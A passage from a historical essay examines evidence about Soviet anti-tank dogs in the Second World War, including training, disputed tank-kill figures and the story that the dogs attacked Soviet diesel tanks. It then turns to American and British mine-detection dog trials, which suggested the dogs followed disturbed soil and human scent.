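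A more basic problem is that nobody can check the report against the original. Yuri Veremeev, a Ukrainian historian, found it in an archive and put selected fragments on his website without an archive reference, so nobody can read the parts he left out or confirm which unit it concerns. Its contents are plausible, and a Soviet officer is unlikely to have invented a report that does not flatter the army, but it is a single document that everyone quotes from the same web page.

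### Standing tanks or moving tanks

The dogs at Kubinka and in Gulik's trials ran at moving tanks. The common explanation for what Vinogradsky saw, that trainers had saved fuel and ammunition by using tanks that neither moved nor fired, is therefore wrong as a description of the whole programme. Some popular accounts give this explanation but also describe a later stage of training with running engines and blank shots.

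A German newspaper article suggests that Soviet trainers used moving tanks in 1941 too. Fritz Lucke, a war correspondent, wrote in the *Berliner Lokalanzeiger* of 1 November that a group of dogs had run towards German vehicles east of Bryansk. They veered off a few yards short, ran back wagging their tails, and then came forward again. The soldiers shot them and found that nobody had primed their charges. Soviet prisoners told the Germans that most of the unit's dogs were badly trained, that only a very few would crawl under "the moving tanks", and that many ran away from exploding firecrackers. The article was propaganda, and prisoners have reasons to tell their captors what they want to hear. But if the prisoners were describing practice sessions, as the firecrackers suggest, the trainers had used both movement and noise, and the dogs had not learned to cope with either before the army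 sent them to the front.

Rushed training would explain much of this. Bezuglov says the dogs needed five to six months of training, but a dog that started when the army began forming its eight new units had at most about eleven weeks before Vinogradsky wrote his report. The army may have given these units some dogs from its pre-war schools, but it cannot have had thousands like Vesta. Lucke's prisoners said that their unit took any breed it could confiscate. The trials, by contrast, used a few dozen dogs from specialist trainers, who presumably left out their worst dogs when presenting to a state commission.

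Shellfire may have mattered more than the movement of the tanks. Trainers could fire blanks, and the Kubinka commission even used flamethrowers, but neither reproduces an artillery barrage that lasts for hours. Vinogradsky blamed the dogs' panic on artillery and mortars and did not mention the tanks' movement. Some units in 1941 may have trained only with silent, standing tanks, since the army was short of everything, but Szewczyk cites no training record from that year that shows this. He says Soviet documents from these months are scarce partly because the Germans destroyed some units and others lost their papers while retreating.

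The German accounts fit the idea that the dogs worked best against stationary vehicles. The tanks at Karachev had stopped and switched off their engines, and von Luck's dog found its vehicle in a quiet village. Szewczyk concludes that the dogs had minimal effect on moving vehicles and that the documented successes typically involved stationary ones. But his article also reproduces several Soviet documents from 1942 and 1943 in which dogs blow up advancing tanks. There are good reasons to discount those documents, but then the pattern rests on a few German stories. Even if the pattern is real, it would not be good evidence about training, because a moving tank is harder to get under than a parked one and its crew is more likely to be alert and shooting, whatever the dog has practised.

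### Training that wore off

Even well-trained dogs needed regular retraining. According to the 1942 instructions in Tank Archives' *Anti-Tank Dog Instructions* (2022), dogs worked flawlessly only if handlers trained them systematically and fed them correctly. Units had to leave the front every ten days for more training. Each company of 81 dogs was to have one working tank to practise with, preferably a captured one. Handlers were to release their dogs at no more than 200 metres, and ideally at 100 to 150. Units were not to use the dogs in sectors where Soviet tanks were fighting.

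According to a document from around March 1943 on the dogs of the 3rd Guards Army, which Szewczyk found in the Russian defence ministry's archive, a dog generally kept its fighting ability for three to four weeks after sufficient training. To maintain this ability, the handler had to release the dog under a moving vehicle at least twice a week. A company on the 1942 pattern would have needed 162 practice runs a week with a single tank, close behind a front where fuel was scarce. The document also records that commanders used handlers as ordinary riflemen, that some expected dogs to reach tanks 300 to 1,500 metres away, and that units neglected the training and dogs lost their habits.

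The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict this, since under that rule a dog that saw no tank for a month would be as keen as before, whereas real animals forget. The routine at the front may also have taught the dogs something new. The 1943 document required handlers to feed them twice a day, the last time at least two to three hours before they took up their positions. That is hard to reconcile with the popular picture of starving dogs, at least by 1943. Unless there was a tank to put the food under, the handler provided every one of those meals in or near a trench. A dog might come to expect food there, which would give it one more reason to run back.

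In October 1943 the army began dissolving its anti-tank dog companies and retraining the dogs to find mines, but Szewczyk mentions reports that some of them kept their anti-tank behaviour until the end of the war. The figure of three to four weeks is therefore better read as an officer's rule of thumb for when a unit stopped being dependable than as a measurement of how long the dogs remembered their training.

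### Counting the tanks

The usual Soviet total is 304 German tanks destroyed by dogs during the war, with an average of 13 dogs lost for each, which implies nearly 4,000 dogs. Szewczyk considers the total inflated, and the figures behind it do not agree well with one another, even without a comparison with German records. Official Russian figures are 192 vehicles damaged or destroyed in 1941 and 1942 and another 48 in 1943, a total of 240. Yet the figure for the whole period from 1941 to May 1944 is only 230. Bezuglov gives a total of more than 300 tanks for 1941 and 1942 alone.

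It is hard to tell how many tanks the dogs hit, partly because Soviet records counted half-tracked personnel carriers and other armoured vehicles as tanks, as Szewczyk found. A bigger difficulty is that the dogs were never the units' only weapon. Under the 1942 instructions, each handler also carried an automatic rifle, an anti-tank grenade and two bottles of incendiary fluid, and went on fighting after releasing his dog. An award application for a Private Losev, killed at Stalingrad on 20 September 1942, credits his dog with one tank and a bundle of grenades with hitting a second. In a unit's total, both could easily be credited to the dogs.

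Losev's unit, the 28th, is an example of how such totals reached headquarters. A report of 1 October 1942 in Tank Archives' *Anti-Tank Dogs at Stalingrad* (2023) gives its strength as 202 men and 202 dogs and claims 30 tanks destroyed or damaged, without separating the dogs' share from that of other weapons. Thirteen of the 30 came from one fight on 13 September, in which a group of 20 men died, so none of the men who released the dogs could have confirmed the number. The report's purpose was to ask the army commander for a letter of gratitude. Other Soviet figures credit the unit with 42 tanks at Stalingrad. The higher number may include later fighting, but neither source breaks it down.

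Award applications have the same weakness, because they were written to win somebody a medal. The application for Sergeant Major Zubko, who fought near Kharkov on 17 May 1942, credits him with eight tanks and an armoured vehicle. He let the tanks come within 20 to 40 metres before releasing his dogs. In a statement, the regiment's commander credited him with seven tanks and reported 15 dogs lost, or about two for each tank, compared with the official average of 13. The application mentions three people dead, while the commander reported four dead and four missing. Releasing the dogs at such short range would explain a better result than usual, since a dog then has only a few seconds to take fright.

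The most careful Soviet record comes from the battle of Kursk in July 1943, where the 27th battalion had placed 52 dogs with three regiments. For the first day of the German attack, the battalion's chronicle credits the dogs with 12 tanks and anti-tank rifles with three. General Bordzilowski, who commanded the engineers on that front, later credited the dogs with 15 tanks and the rifles with another six. His higher figures may include later days of the battle, although 15 is also the sum of the chronicle's two figures. According to the chronicle, handlers usually sent two or three dogs at each tank, and the damage could hardly be described because the tanks had stayed on ground the Germans held and many of the men who saw the explosions were dead.

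Postwar accounts could also add mistakes. According to their unit's battle report, Privates Popov and Duchnik each used a dog to blow up a tank near the Ukrainian village of Privolnoye on 8 May 1943. In a later Russian book, the same fight takes place in Czechoslovakia on 8 May 1945, and the men are called Pavlov and Dunnikov.

German sources cannot settle the total either. They confirm that dogs were present in several of these battles, but they rarely mention a loss. A witness to a fight in late November 1941 counted 42 dead "mine-dogs" in the snow and had not heard of one that succeeded. General Raus, who commanded panzer troops that autumn, wrote that there was no evidence of any German tank lost to a dog, which conflicts with Carell's story from Karachev. Szewczyk suggests that German crews at Kursk may have attributed the explosions to ordinary mines. It is reasonable to believe that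 dogs destroyed some tanks and that the true number was well below 304. A more exact figure would require matching each Soviet claim to the German vehicle returns for that day.

### Bunker dogs at Fort Belvoir

The United States tried a similar idea in 1943 and dropped it before any dog went into battle. At Fort Belvoir in Virginia, army trainers taught dogs to carry a bomb in canvas pouches into a bunker and sit there until a timer set off the bomb. The explosions were simulated in training. The dogs often returned to their handlers without entering the bunker or without waiting inside long enough. The trainers expected this to happen more often under enemy fire, with live bombs, and the army ended the programme on 17 December 1943. Attempts to revive it in 1944 and 1945 failed.

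This was the same behaviour Vinogradsky had described two years earlier, and it appeared without any shellfire to cause it. The American task was harder than the Soviet one in one way. A dog that crawls under a tank sets off its charge at once, while a dog in a bunker has to stay there, away from its handler, with nothing to do. Running back was also more dangerous for the handlers, because the timer kept going wherever the dog went.

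*Ground Dog Day* (Hammerstrom, 2005) says that a plan to send dogs with explosives into bunkers was also rejected because trainers would have found it too hard to teach a dog to tell an enemy bunker from a friendly one. The Soviet instructions dealt with the equivalent problem by keeping the dogs away from Soviet tanks. The two American explanations are compatible, since a dog that could not be trusted to stay in a bunker would be unsuitable even if it could tell whose bunker it was.

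Engineers at Camp Evans in New Jersey worked on a version without the timer. Carl's *The Caves of Camp Evans*, which draws on a declassified report, says they began testing in November 1943 with artificial caves made of telephone poles and earth. They trained dogs and young pigs to look for food inside, and built radio receivers that would set off a charge when an operator sent a signal. The operator could hold back the signal if the animal turned round. Carl writes as though the animals later went into combat, but he names no place or date.

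## Did the dogs seek out Soviet tanks?

The most famous claim about the anti-tank dogs is that they attacked their own side. War History Online's *Stalin’s kamikaze Canines, Soviets Trained Dogs to Blow up Tanks* gives a typical version, in which Soviet trainers used diesel tanks, the Germans mainly drove petrol ones, and the dogs' keen sense of smell tended to lead them to Russian tanks. If that is right, the intended target was a German tank and the proxy cue was the smell of diesel.

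Soviet documents from 1942 and 1943 support the story's claim that the dogs endangered Soviet tanks. The retellings cite no training record, trial report or eyewitness for its other claim, that the smell of diesel attracted the dogs.

The first claim can be true without the second. In the version on Damn Interesting, the dogs had learned to look for food under a Soviet tank, so some of them turned round in battle and crawled under a friendly one. This explanation doesn't involve fuel. The same account says other dogs ran away from the rumble of a diesel engine. German tanks had petrol engines, so taken literally, this would mean the dogs were afraid of Soviet tanks, but the writer probably just meant a tank engine.

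### The books behind the story

Retellings that give references usually cite page 43 of Steven Zaloga's *The Red Army of the Great Patriotic War* (1989) for the claim that the trainers used diesel tanks, and page 205 of Chris Bishop's *The Encyclopedia of Weapons of World War II* (2002) for the claim that the dogs followed the familiar smell. Zaloga's book is a short illustrated guide to the Soviet army, and Bishop's is a survey of some 1,500 weapons, including ships and aircraft. Neither is a study of the dogs. The retellings repeat the two claims without giving a unit, date, trainer or witness. If either writer relied on a Soviet document or a veteran's memory, the retellings don't cite it.

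Zaloga wrote about the dogs again in 1998, in a Red Army handbook co-written with Leland Ness. The passage, which Szewczyk quotes, covers the explosives, the feeding under tanks, the number of units and the dispute over how many vehicles the dogs destroyed. It does not mention fuel or attacks on Soviet tanks, but it is only a few sentences long, so the omission is not a retraction. But Szewczyk also leaves fuel out of a much longer article, even though he lists the danger to Soviet armour among the weapon's faults.

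The story probably succeeded partly because its claim about engines is true. The T-34 and the KV, the best-known Soviet tanks of 1941, ran on diesel, and the main German tanks ran on petrol. The doubtful claims are that the dogs trained on those Soviet tanks and that they told tanks apart by their fuel.

### Which tanks the trainers used

According to Bezuglov, engineers in the 1935 trial at Kubinka built protective devices for the T-27, T-37, T-26 and BT-series tanks. All of these burned petrol. The T-27 and T-37 had lorry engines, the T-26 had an air-cooled engine of British design, and the BT tanks of that time had aircraft engines. The Red Army had no diesel tanks in service in 1935, and the first production models came at the end of 1939.

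The tank that a dog blew up in the trials of 1939 and 1940 was an MS-1, a light tank from the late 1920s that also burned petrol. The blog Tank Archives, which translated the report on those trials, argues that this refutes the diesel story. It claims that training dogs on brand-new T-34s or KVs would have been wasteful, so trainers used obsolete petrol tanks that the dogs would not see or smell on the battlefield.

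The argument about waste is sensible, but the report is weaker evidence than the blog claims. Engineers planning to blow up a tank would choose one that nobody needs, so we can learn little from the MS-1 about the tanks that dogs practised under every day. The report does not list the tanks used in the other trials, where the dogs carried dummy pouches. Neither set of trials shows what trainers used in the late summer of 1941, when the army was hurriedly forming new dog units.

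A reader of the blog raised another difficulty, that most Soviet tanks in 1941 were still obsolete models. The blogger replied that the army had not consisted mostly of MS-1s since the early 1930s. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because the T-26 and the BT were also old petrol tanks, and the army still had thousands of them. Diesel tanks made up only about a tenth of the Soviet fleet when Germany invaded, so dogs trained on a T-26 could have met another one in battle.

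The age of the Soviet tank fleet nevertheless makes the diesel story less likely. A trainer who borrowed whatever tank was available in 1941 probably got an older one that burned petrol, as German tanks did. A dog trained on that tank and guided by the smell of fuel should have preferred a German tank to a diesel T-34.

The diesel story could still be true if the dogs were trained with diesel tractors. Szewczyk does not say which kind of tractor the trainers used, but the Stalinets S-65, which the army used to tow heavy guns, had a diesel engine. A dog trained with one could have learned to associate the smell of diesel with food without ever going near a T-34, so a list of tank models cannot settle the question.

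By 1942 the army wanted at least some dogs to train on German vehicles. That year's instructions, also translated by Tank Archives, gave no reason for preferring a captured tank for practice. Commanders may have wanted the dogs to get used to German tanks, or wanted to keep Soviet tanks for fighting. Either way, a dog that practised under a captured German tank was crawling under a petrol engine. The number of companies that received such a tank is unknown.

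### What Raus heard from prisoners

Only one account of dogs destroying Soviet tanks has any claim to come from the war itself, and it is German. Szewczyk quotes it from the memoirs of General Erhard Raus. Describing the fighting in early October 1941, Raus wrote of reports that dogs running from German tank fire had several times sheltered under Russian tanks, which then blew up.

An earlier text, a study that former German officers prepared for the US Army after the war, shows where the reports came from. Operation Big Buzz's *history highlights 3 anti tank dogs* (2012) quotes the study. The officer quoted is unnamed, but his wording is so close to the memoirs that he was probably Raus. The study differs from the memoirs in three important ways.

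| Point | Study for the US Army | Raus's memoirs |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported the explosions | Russian prisoners of war | Nobody named |
| How often it happened | "Several mine dogs" | "Several times" |
| German tanks lost to dogs | The writer knew of no case | No evidence of any case |

The memoirs sound more certain than the study but give less information about the source. In the study, an officer relays what prisoners told the Germans, and he speaks only for himself when he says he knew of no German losses. Operation Big Buzz dates the study to June 1949 and its interviews to 1947 and 1948, so the interviews took place at least six years after the fighting. We do not know whether the prisoners saw the explosions or heard about them from other soldiers.

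Both texts also end by saying that the dogs disappeared as suddenly as they had arrived. That may have been true where the writer was serving, but Soviet units went on using dogs at Kharkov, Stalingrad and Kursk, so he evidently knew only about the dogs in his own area.

Still, the prisoners' story is believable. Dogs did run back under fire, the lever worked under Soviet tanks too, and handlers could not easily disarm a dog's charge once it had left. In the routine Szewczyk quotes from the chronicle of a battalion at Kursk, handlers removed the safety pin just before releasing the dog, so a dog that then changed direction was carrying a live charge.

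According to the account, the dogs behaved this way because they were fleeing gunfire and looking for protection. Neither version mentions fuel, smell or the tanks used in training. Raus therefore offers second-hand evidence at best that dogs blew up Soviet tanks, and none for the diesel explanation.

### Rules for keeping the dogs away

The Soviet army's 1942 instructions are better evidence that the danger was real, because the army wrote them for its own officers. In an attack, commanders could use the dogs only if no Soviet tanks were accompanying the infantry or fighting in the same direction. In defence, a division could use its dog company in battle if it had no tanks attached.

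The document from around March 1943 on the 3rd Guards Army's dogs is more explicit. It warns that the dogs were a danger to friendly armoured units and prohibits using them in joint operations with friendly vehicles. Yet it also tells dog units on the offensive to cooperate closely with infantry, artillery and armoured units. Perhaps this meant coordinating in order to stay apart, since otherwise the two orders conflict.

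Neither document describes a dog attacking a Soviet tank. The rules may have followed accidents in 1941, or an officer may have seen that a weapon designed to explode under tanks should not be near Soviet tanks. Armies also restrict the use of ordinary mines near their own vehicles, so the rules alone don't show that the dogs preferred Soviet tanks.

The rules also apply to every kind of Soviet tank. If officers had believed that diesel was the problem, they could have allowed dogs to fight beside the T-60 and T-70, light tanks with petrol engines that Soviet factories built in large numbers during the war. The lack of an exception is only weak evidence against the diesel explanation, because a simple ban is easier to follow in battle than one that depends on the engine.

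### Three explanations

Suppose a soldier in a trench sees a dog run towards the Germans, turn round and crawl under a Soviet tank. The soldier would find it hard to tell why. The dog may have followed a familiar fuel smell. It may have learned to go under any tank and found this one easier to reach. Or it may have been frightened and run back to somewhere it knew.

They do make different predictions. In the table, the dog has trained on a Soviet diesel tank unless the first column says otherwise.

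| Situation | Familiar fuel smell | Any tank | Flight to a familiar place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shooting, with a German tank and a Soviet diesel tank equally near | Prefers the Soviet tank | Goes to either | Has no reason to turn back |
| The same, but the Soviet tank burns petrol | No preference | Goes to either | Has no reason to turn back |
| Heavy fire, with Soviet tanks near the trenches | Goes to a diesel tank if it can smell one | Goes to the easiest tank to reach | Runs back to the trenches or under a Soviet tank |
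| Heavy fire, with no Soviet tanks nearby | Goes to a German tank or searches | Goes to a German tank | Runs back to the trenches |
| Dog trained only on a captured German tank | Prefers German tanks | Goes to either | Still runs back under fire |

The fuel explanation also depends on the wind. Wind from the Soviet side would carry the smell of Soviet tanks to a dog running towards the Germans, while wind from the German side would carry it away. If the smell of fuel caused the attacks, they should have been more common when the wind came from behind the dogs.

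#### A familiar fuel smell

No document in Szewczyk's article or in the translations by Tank Archives describes a dog choosing between tanks by smell. The attacks on German vehicles do not disprove the explanation, since a dog that preferred diesel might still crawl under a petrol tank if it found no diesel one. But the explanation requires that the dog trained with a diesel engine, relied on the smell of the fuel more than on the tank's noise, shape or movement, and could pick out that smell in the smoke of a battle. Dogs have excellent noses, so this is possible, though it is a lot to assume without any observation to support it.

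Soviet tanks may have shared other features that the dogs recognised, such as the smell of their grease or crews, or the sound of their tracks. A dog trained on a T-26 might then have preferred Soviet tanks even though its training vehicle burned petrol. Evidence about engines cannot rule this out. But a T-34 weighed nearly three times as much as a T-26 and looked and sounded quite different, so a dog that knew the older tank may not have found the newer one especially familiar.

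#### A learned response to any tank

This explanation needs the fewest assumptions. In the pre-war trials the dogs ran at Soviet tanks, because those were the tanks the army had. A dog fed under a Soviet tank had no reason to avoid one later. To teach the dogs to tell Soviet tanks from German ones, trainers would have needed both kinds, with food only under the German tanks, and no surviving description of the training mentions this.

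Most of the protective devices in the Kubinka trial did not deter the dogs, which suggests that the details of a tank mattered little to them. Bezuglov adds that when handlers released dogs from 100 metres at an angle of 45 degrees to a tank's course, the dogs mostly attacked it from the front and seldom chased it from behind. They seem to have responded to approaching tanks, or at least to have reached them most easily. In battle, the approaching tank would usually have been the German one in front of the trench, but a Soviet tank driving forward to counterattack would also have been approaching the dog.

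Paul Carell's popular history describes dogs trying to get under vehicles and gun-limbers, the two-wheeled carts used to tow guns, during fighting on the Donets in May 1942. Szewczyk reproduces this account. A limber has no engine or fuel tank, so if Carell was right, some dogs had learned to go under almost anything with enough space beneath it. But Carell was not a careful source, and a frightened dog might also crawl under a limber to hide.

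#### Flight to a familiar place

The best-supported account of what dogs did under fire is that they fled, as Captain Vinogradsky reported in October 1941. According to Operation Big Buzz, his report's conclusions blamed a shortage of properly trained dogs and poor training methods, among other causes. Operation Big Buzz does not list fuel as one of them.

Szewczyk found a June 1942 newspaper story in the German-controlled press of occupied Poland that describes the same behaviour on a larger scale. It quoted a captured Soviet sergeant called Vladimirovich, who supposedly said that his side planned to release 800 dogs on a narrow strip near Kharkov, but the dogs turned back under German fire, jumped on the Soviet soldiers and exploded among them. The newspaper was printing propaganda, and the number is hard to believe because even a full dog unit in 1941 was meant to have only 504 dogs. But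 a propagandist who wanted to humiliate the Red Army could have claimed that the dogs destroyed Soviet tanks, and in this story they ran back to their own soldiers instead.

Flight alone does not explain why a dog would go under a Soviet tank instead of into a trench. The space under a tank is dark and sheltered, which may be reason enough for a frightened animal, but a dog that had eaten many meals there had a further reason. If the second and third explanations are combined, gunfire would make the dog turn round, and its training would make the underside of a tank an attractive place to stop. This fits Raus's account better than either explanation alone, and it doesn't require the dogs to have preferred diesel.

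The evidence therefore suggests that the dogs that returned to the trenches were fleeing. It also suggests that dogs endangered Soviet tanks because they responded to tanks in general, though flight may have contributed. It is unknown how often this led to an explosion. Raus's prisoners may have been describing two or three real accidents, or a rumour spreading among frightened soldiers.

### Records that could decide it

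The most useful evidence would be a training log from the summer or autumn of 1941 that listed the vehicles used. A log with only T-26s or petrol tractors would rule out the diesel explanation for that unit. If the log included T-34s or a diesel tractor, the explanation would be possible, but a historian would still have to show that the dogs followed the fuel and not some other feature of the tank.

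Historians could check whether dogs blew up any Soviet tanks by comparing the positions of dog units with the loss reports of nearby tank brigades. A charge exploding under the hull should have damaged the floor and running gear. This method would miss some cases, because Soviet crews, like German ones, could have mistaken a dog's charge for an ordinary mine, especially as the army treated the dogs as a secret weapon.

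The dog units' own papers may be less helpful. The 1942 instructions required company commanders to record and report every successful use of the dogs, but didn't require the same for failures. Some units did discuss what had gone wrong. In the Kursk chronicle, for example, German tanks drove round one platoon because it was in the wrong place. Szewczyk's extracts from the chronicle include no case of a dog attacking a Soviet tank, but by 1943 the rules were supposed to keep the dogs and Soviet tanks apart.

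German interrogation records might contain a more direct account of the prisoners' story. Carell wrote that the 3rd Panzer Division captured three Soviet soldiers with their dogs at the end of September 1941 and questioned them about their unit. If records of similar interrogations survive from the divisions Raus described, they might include whether a prisoner had seen a dog destroy a Soviet tank, what kind of tank it was and what the dog was doing just before.

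Even a well-documented explosion would not show which cue the dog had followed. Soviet trainers could have tested that with dummy charges and two tanks of the same model, one diesel and one petrol, such as the BT-7, which existed in both versions by 1940. They would have needed to release each dog midway between the tanks, with no shooting, and swap the tanks' positions between runs. A clear preference for the engine used in training would have supported the diesel story. Repeating the test with recorded gunfire and a trench behind the dogs would have shown how many ran back to the trench instead of to a tank.

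## Mine dogs that searched for disturbed soil and human scent

Unlike a tank dog, which died the first time it succeeded, a mine dog could run hundreds of practice trails while its trainers watched what kinds of mistakes it made. The US Army began training mine dogs in 1943, after German troops in North Africa laid nonmetallic mines that mechanical detectors could not find. The wartime dogs failed, and the Army tried again in the late 1960s. In 1974 one of its researchers concluded that most of the newer dogs were finding places where somebody had dug.

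### Training by electric shock

*Dogs and National Defense* (Waller, 1958) explains that the wartime trainers buried electrified traps that gave the dog a light shock when it touched them. Once the dog had learned that objects in the ground could hurt it, the trainers taught it to avoid anything foreign to the terrain. It had to sit one to four paces from a buried mine and halt at a trip wire.

Looking back in 1974, Romba identified a flaw in this method. A dog may notice the emplacement cues around a mine before it reaches the mine. If shocks have followed those cues, the dog comes to fear them too. It then stops at the first trace of digging, so its handler can't tell where the mine is or whether there is one. Romba doubted that more punishment could get the dog moving forward again. He added that under severe stress some dogs quit working, even when their trainers threatened or hurt them.

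A dog trained with shocks also has no way to discover this kind of error. It sits down at an empty hole to avoid pain, feels none, and has no reason to act differently next time. A dog working for food gets nothing there and can learn to ignore such holes.

The dogs nevertheless impressed the officers at a demonstration at Fort Belvoir. *Why Did Mine Dogs Work for the Brits* (Dog Law Reporter blog, 2011) takes its description of the event from Michael Lemish's history of American war dogs. The trainers had planted wooden, plastic and metal mines 18 inches apart in a plot about 12 feet square. The dogs missed 20 percent of the mines and also alerted at 20 percent of the spots without a mine. The trainers wanted each dog to sit one pace, or about 30 inches, from a mine, so a dog that did this could easily have been nearer to a different one. The blog does not explain how the judges matched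 each sit to a mine.

Evans's *A Brief History of Mine Detection Dogs* gives the same percentages and adds that the dogs also reacted to an area where the mines had been buried for eight months. Fresh digging cannot explain that reaction, but noticing that an area is mined is much easier than finding each mine.

The Army sent its mine dogs to the Mediterranean in 1944, but accounts disagree about where. Waller writes that two units went to North Africa, where the dogs found 51 percent of the planted mines in one test that September and 48 percent in another. The Corps of Engineers wanted at least 90 percent. According to Evans, the 228th Engineer Mine Detection Company took a hundred dogs to Italy in June, suffered "substantial" casualties, and withdrew by September. Dog Law Reporter says the company landed in North Africa in May and then moved to Naples, which could reconcile the two accounts.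 It also reports that the dogs had gone a long time without refresher training and found only about 30 percent of the mines in later tests.

None of these accounts gives a figure for false alerts in the Mediterranean or describes what the dogs were smelling, so blaming emplacement cues for the failure would be a guess. Old digging on established German minefields, the gap in training, and gunfire may each have contributed. The company's veterinary officer wrote in January 1945 that shellfire could drive the dogs "crazy with fear".

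### Training by food

British trainers used meat instead of shocks. *In Dogs We Trust* (Kirk, 2013) describes a course of about three months with four stages. First the dog found mines lying on the ground, each with a piece of meat on top. Then the trainers buried the mines with only the tops showing and put the meat there. In the third stage they rubbed the mines with meat and buried them completely, and the handler carried the reward. In the last stage they buried clean mines as an enemy would. If the dog sat in the wrong place, the handler checked the spot but did not punish the dog.

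The trainers had removed the smell of meat by the end of the course, but the smell of digging remained. From the second stage on, they had to dig a hole for each mine, and Kirk doesn't mention any holes dug without mines, so a dog could have finished the course by learning to sit at loosened soil.

A 1943 trial had the same weakness, because the mines had been in the road for only 24 hours and the traces of digging were still fresh. Evans describes how three dogs and a soldier with a metal detector searched the same kilometre of road for ten mines. The dogs found nine in 32 minutes, while the soldier found four in 22 minutes and missed all of the low-metal mines. The army was impressed enough to form four dog platoons.

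The platoons did worse in the field. At Carpiquet airfield in Normandy, in the summer of 1944, the dogs missed numerous mines and the platoon commander lost a foot. In the Netherlands the following winter, the army decided that the dogs were too unreliable for known minefields and used them mainly to check places where mines were only rumoured. They searched 155 miles of railway, 73 miles of ground under power lines and 77,000 square yards of other land, and found 29 mines. In February 1945 one platoon helped clear a minefield that held 545 improvised mines known as picric pots and 333 other mines. The dogs found 112 of the pots and 100 of the others, about a quarter of the total. Evans also notes that the British found recently laid mines easier for dogs to detect. Romba had reported the same thing earlier, and took it as a sign that British dogs too relied on traces of digging.

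Herbert Lloyd, who ran the British training, blamed the American failure partly on electric shocks, which he thought made dogs alert over too wide an area. That is plausible for a dog that has learned to stay several feet from a mine. But his own dogs missed three-quarters of the mines in that Dutch field, so food rewards alone were not enough. In 1948 he wrote that a small percentage of dogs trained by reward could find mines 3 to 12 inches deep "almost faultlessly", however long the mines had been there. The field results do not support this, unless he meant a few exceptional dogs.

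### The British dispute

After the war the British army asked scientists to find out what its dogs could do. A veterinary officer, Major Cawthorne, cut the olfactory nerves of four trained mine dogs and performed a sham operation on two others. The four dogs with cut nerves did only slightly worse at finding mines. But they also still reacted normally to a bitch in season, so the surgery may not have worked, and the result doesn't establish that they used some other sense to find mines.

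The anatomist Solly Zuckerman took over the problem, and his assistants began experiments in 1951. They first had dogs search covered wells lined with breeze blocks, so that nobody had to dig. The dogs could tell which wells held mines, wooden cubes and other hidden objects. The assistants then laid mines in a field and added dummy sites, where they disturbed the soil but buried nothing. The dogs did worse there than at the wells. In another test, they stripped the topsoil from a whole field, laid the mines, and put the soil back so that no spot looked different from any other. The dogs were of no practical use there. Kirk reports that the dogs seemed to react mainly to recently disturbed soil, which trials with mines of different ages also suggested.

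The stripped field is good evidence that the dogs had relied on traces of digging, because loosened soil was now everywhere and could not guide them. It is weaker evidence on whether they could smell mines at all, since so much fresh soil might have masked a weak odour. The dogs may also have performed below their best, because Zuckerman wanted dogs that would work for anyone and kept switching their handlers until their success rate collapsed and he had to stop. Individual dogs also differed. In a test of three, Duke found fewer mines as they got deeper, Frank did equally well at every depth, and Slam did better with deeper ones. Zuckerman's team treated Duke as the normal dog. A deeper mine requires a bigger hole, so Slam may have been following the digging, but nobody tested that.

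Zuckerman concluded in 1956 that dogs were of no practical use for finding mines. He repeated this publicly in 1982, when Britain had to clear Argentine minefields in the Falkland Islands. Peter Norbury, who had commanded one of the first dog platoons in 1944 and 1945, replied that his two intact feet were proof that his dogs had consistently found mines in all sorts of conditions.

Norbury and Zuckerman may both have described their dogs accurately. Norbury's platoon worked behind an advancing army, where many of the mines had probably been laid recently. A dog that follows loosened soil will find many such mines, and its handler will have no reason to doubt that it smells the mines themselves. When Zuckerman removed the cue of loosened soil, his dogs' ability to find mines seemed to disappear. The fact that Norbury kept his feet is weak evidence that his dogs could smell mines, because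 a commander who lost his at Carpiquet could have cited the injury as evidence that they couldn't.

### Following people and other dogs

When mines and booby traps became a major cause of American casualties in Vietnam, the US Army returned to the idea of mine dogs and trained them with food rewards. Romba's 1970 report describes early experiments for the new programme. Researchers threw eight bundles of mine parts and explosive powder into the brush along 150 yards of dirt road. On average, the four dogs found only one to three bundles. Whenever a dog missed one, its trainer called it back and made it sit at the spot for a minute. When the dogs then ran the same course in the opposite direction, they found almost all the bundles.

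Romba suspected that the dogs were smelling the places where another dog had sat. He had all four run the same course, taking turns to go first. The first dog did no better than before, but the second, third and fourth made perfect or nearly perfect runs. In another experiment, the first dog sat at every mine for a minute, and the researchers then picked up the mine and threw it 3 to 8 feet away. The second dog typically searched hard where the first had sat, and hardly approached the mine until it was within about two feet. This showed that the second dog was guided by the first dog's scent rather than by the mine.

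The dogs also responded to human scent. They probably detected trip wires by sight, but they usually stopped abruptly before seeing a wire, at the point where the person who laid it had crossed their path. When a soldier walked quickly along a trail and dropped grenades in plain view two or three feet to the side, the dogs sat at only 30 percent of them. Nobody had dug or lingered there, so little besides the grenade itself could attract a dog.

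*Mine, Booby-Trap, Tripwire and Tunnel Detection* (Carr-Harris and Thal, 1970) reports a small test of how long such traces last. Carr-Harris and Thal worked for the company that trained the first Vietnam mine dogs. They rested two of its dogs for two weeks, then ran them on practice trails of different ages.

| Age of trail | Targets for each dog | Jack found | Toby found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 16 | 87% | 87% |
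| 24 hours | 16 | 70% | 78% |
| 48 hours | 8 | 25% | 25% |
| Two weeks, first run | 4 | 0% | 25% |
| Two weeks, second run | 4 | 75% | 50% |

A mine should not lose most of its smell in two days, but human scent and crushed plants might. The dogs did better on their second run over the two-week-old trail, which also fits Romba's finding that dogs return to places where a dog has sat, although they may have remembered the spots. The percentages are rough because there were only two dogs and few targets on the older trails.

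Carr-Harris and Thal admitted that the exact stimulus their dogs used "was and is unknown". They assumed that a dog habitually uses whichever part of the evidence takes the least effort to find. If so, a dog on a trail with fresh footprints and loosened soil has little reason to sniff for explosives.

### Two ways of finding a mine

By 1974 Romba had concluded from the dogs' mistakes that most of them began to search when they smelled disturbed earth, damaged plants or humans. They followed the scent to its source and sat where it was strongest.

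Two behaviours showed that the dogs were using this strategy. They sat where there were traces of digging but no mine, and they sat at mines that Romba believed were buried too deeply or hidden too well for any dog to smell. Sitting at a mine counts as a success, so a trainer who looked only at the scores would not have noticed the second behaviour. Romba wrote that a dog using this strategy misses very few of the mines in its path but gives frequent false alerts. He also pointed out that a trainer could teach the strategy without using any mines.

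Other dogs followed the same traces to their source but then checked for a foreign object in the ground. They sat at buried cigarette packs and empty milk cartons as well as at mines, and rarely sat where there had only been digging. They could also alert to a foreign object with no traces of digging around it, but they missed some well-hidden mines.

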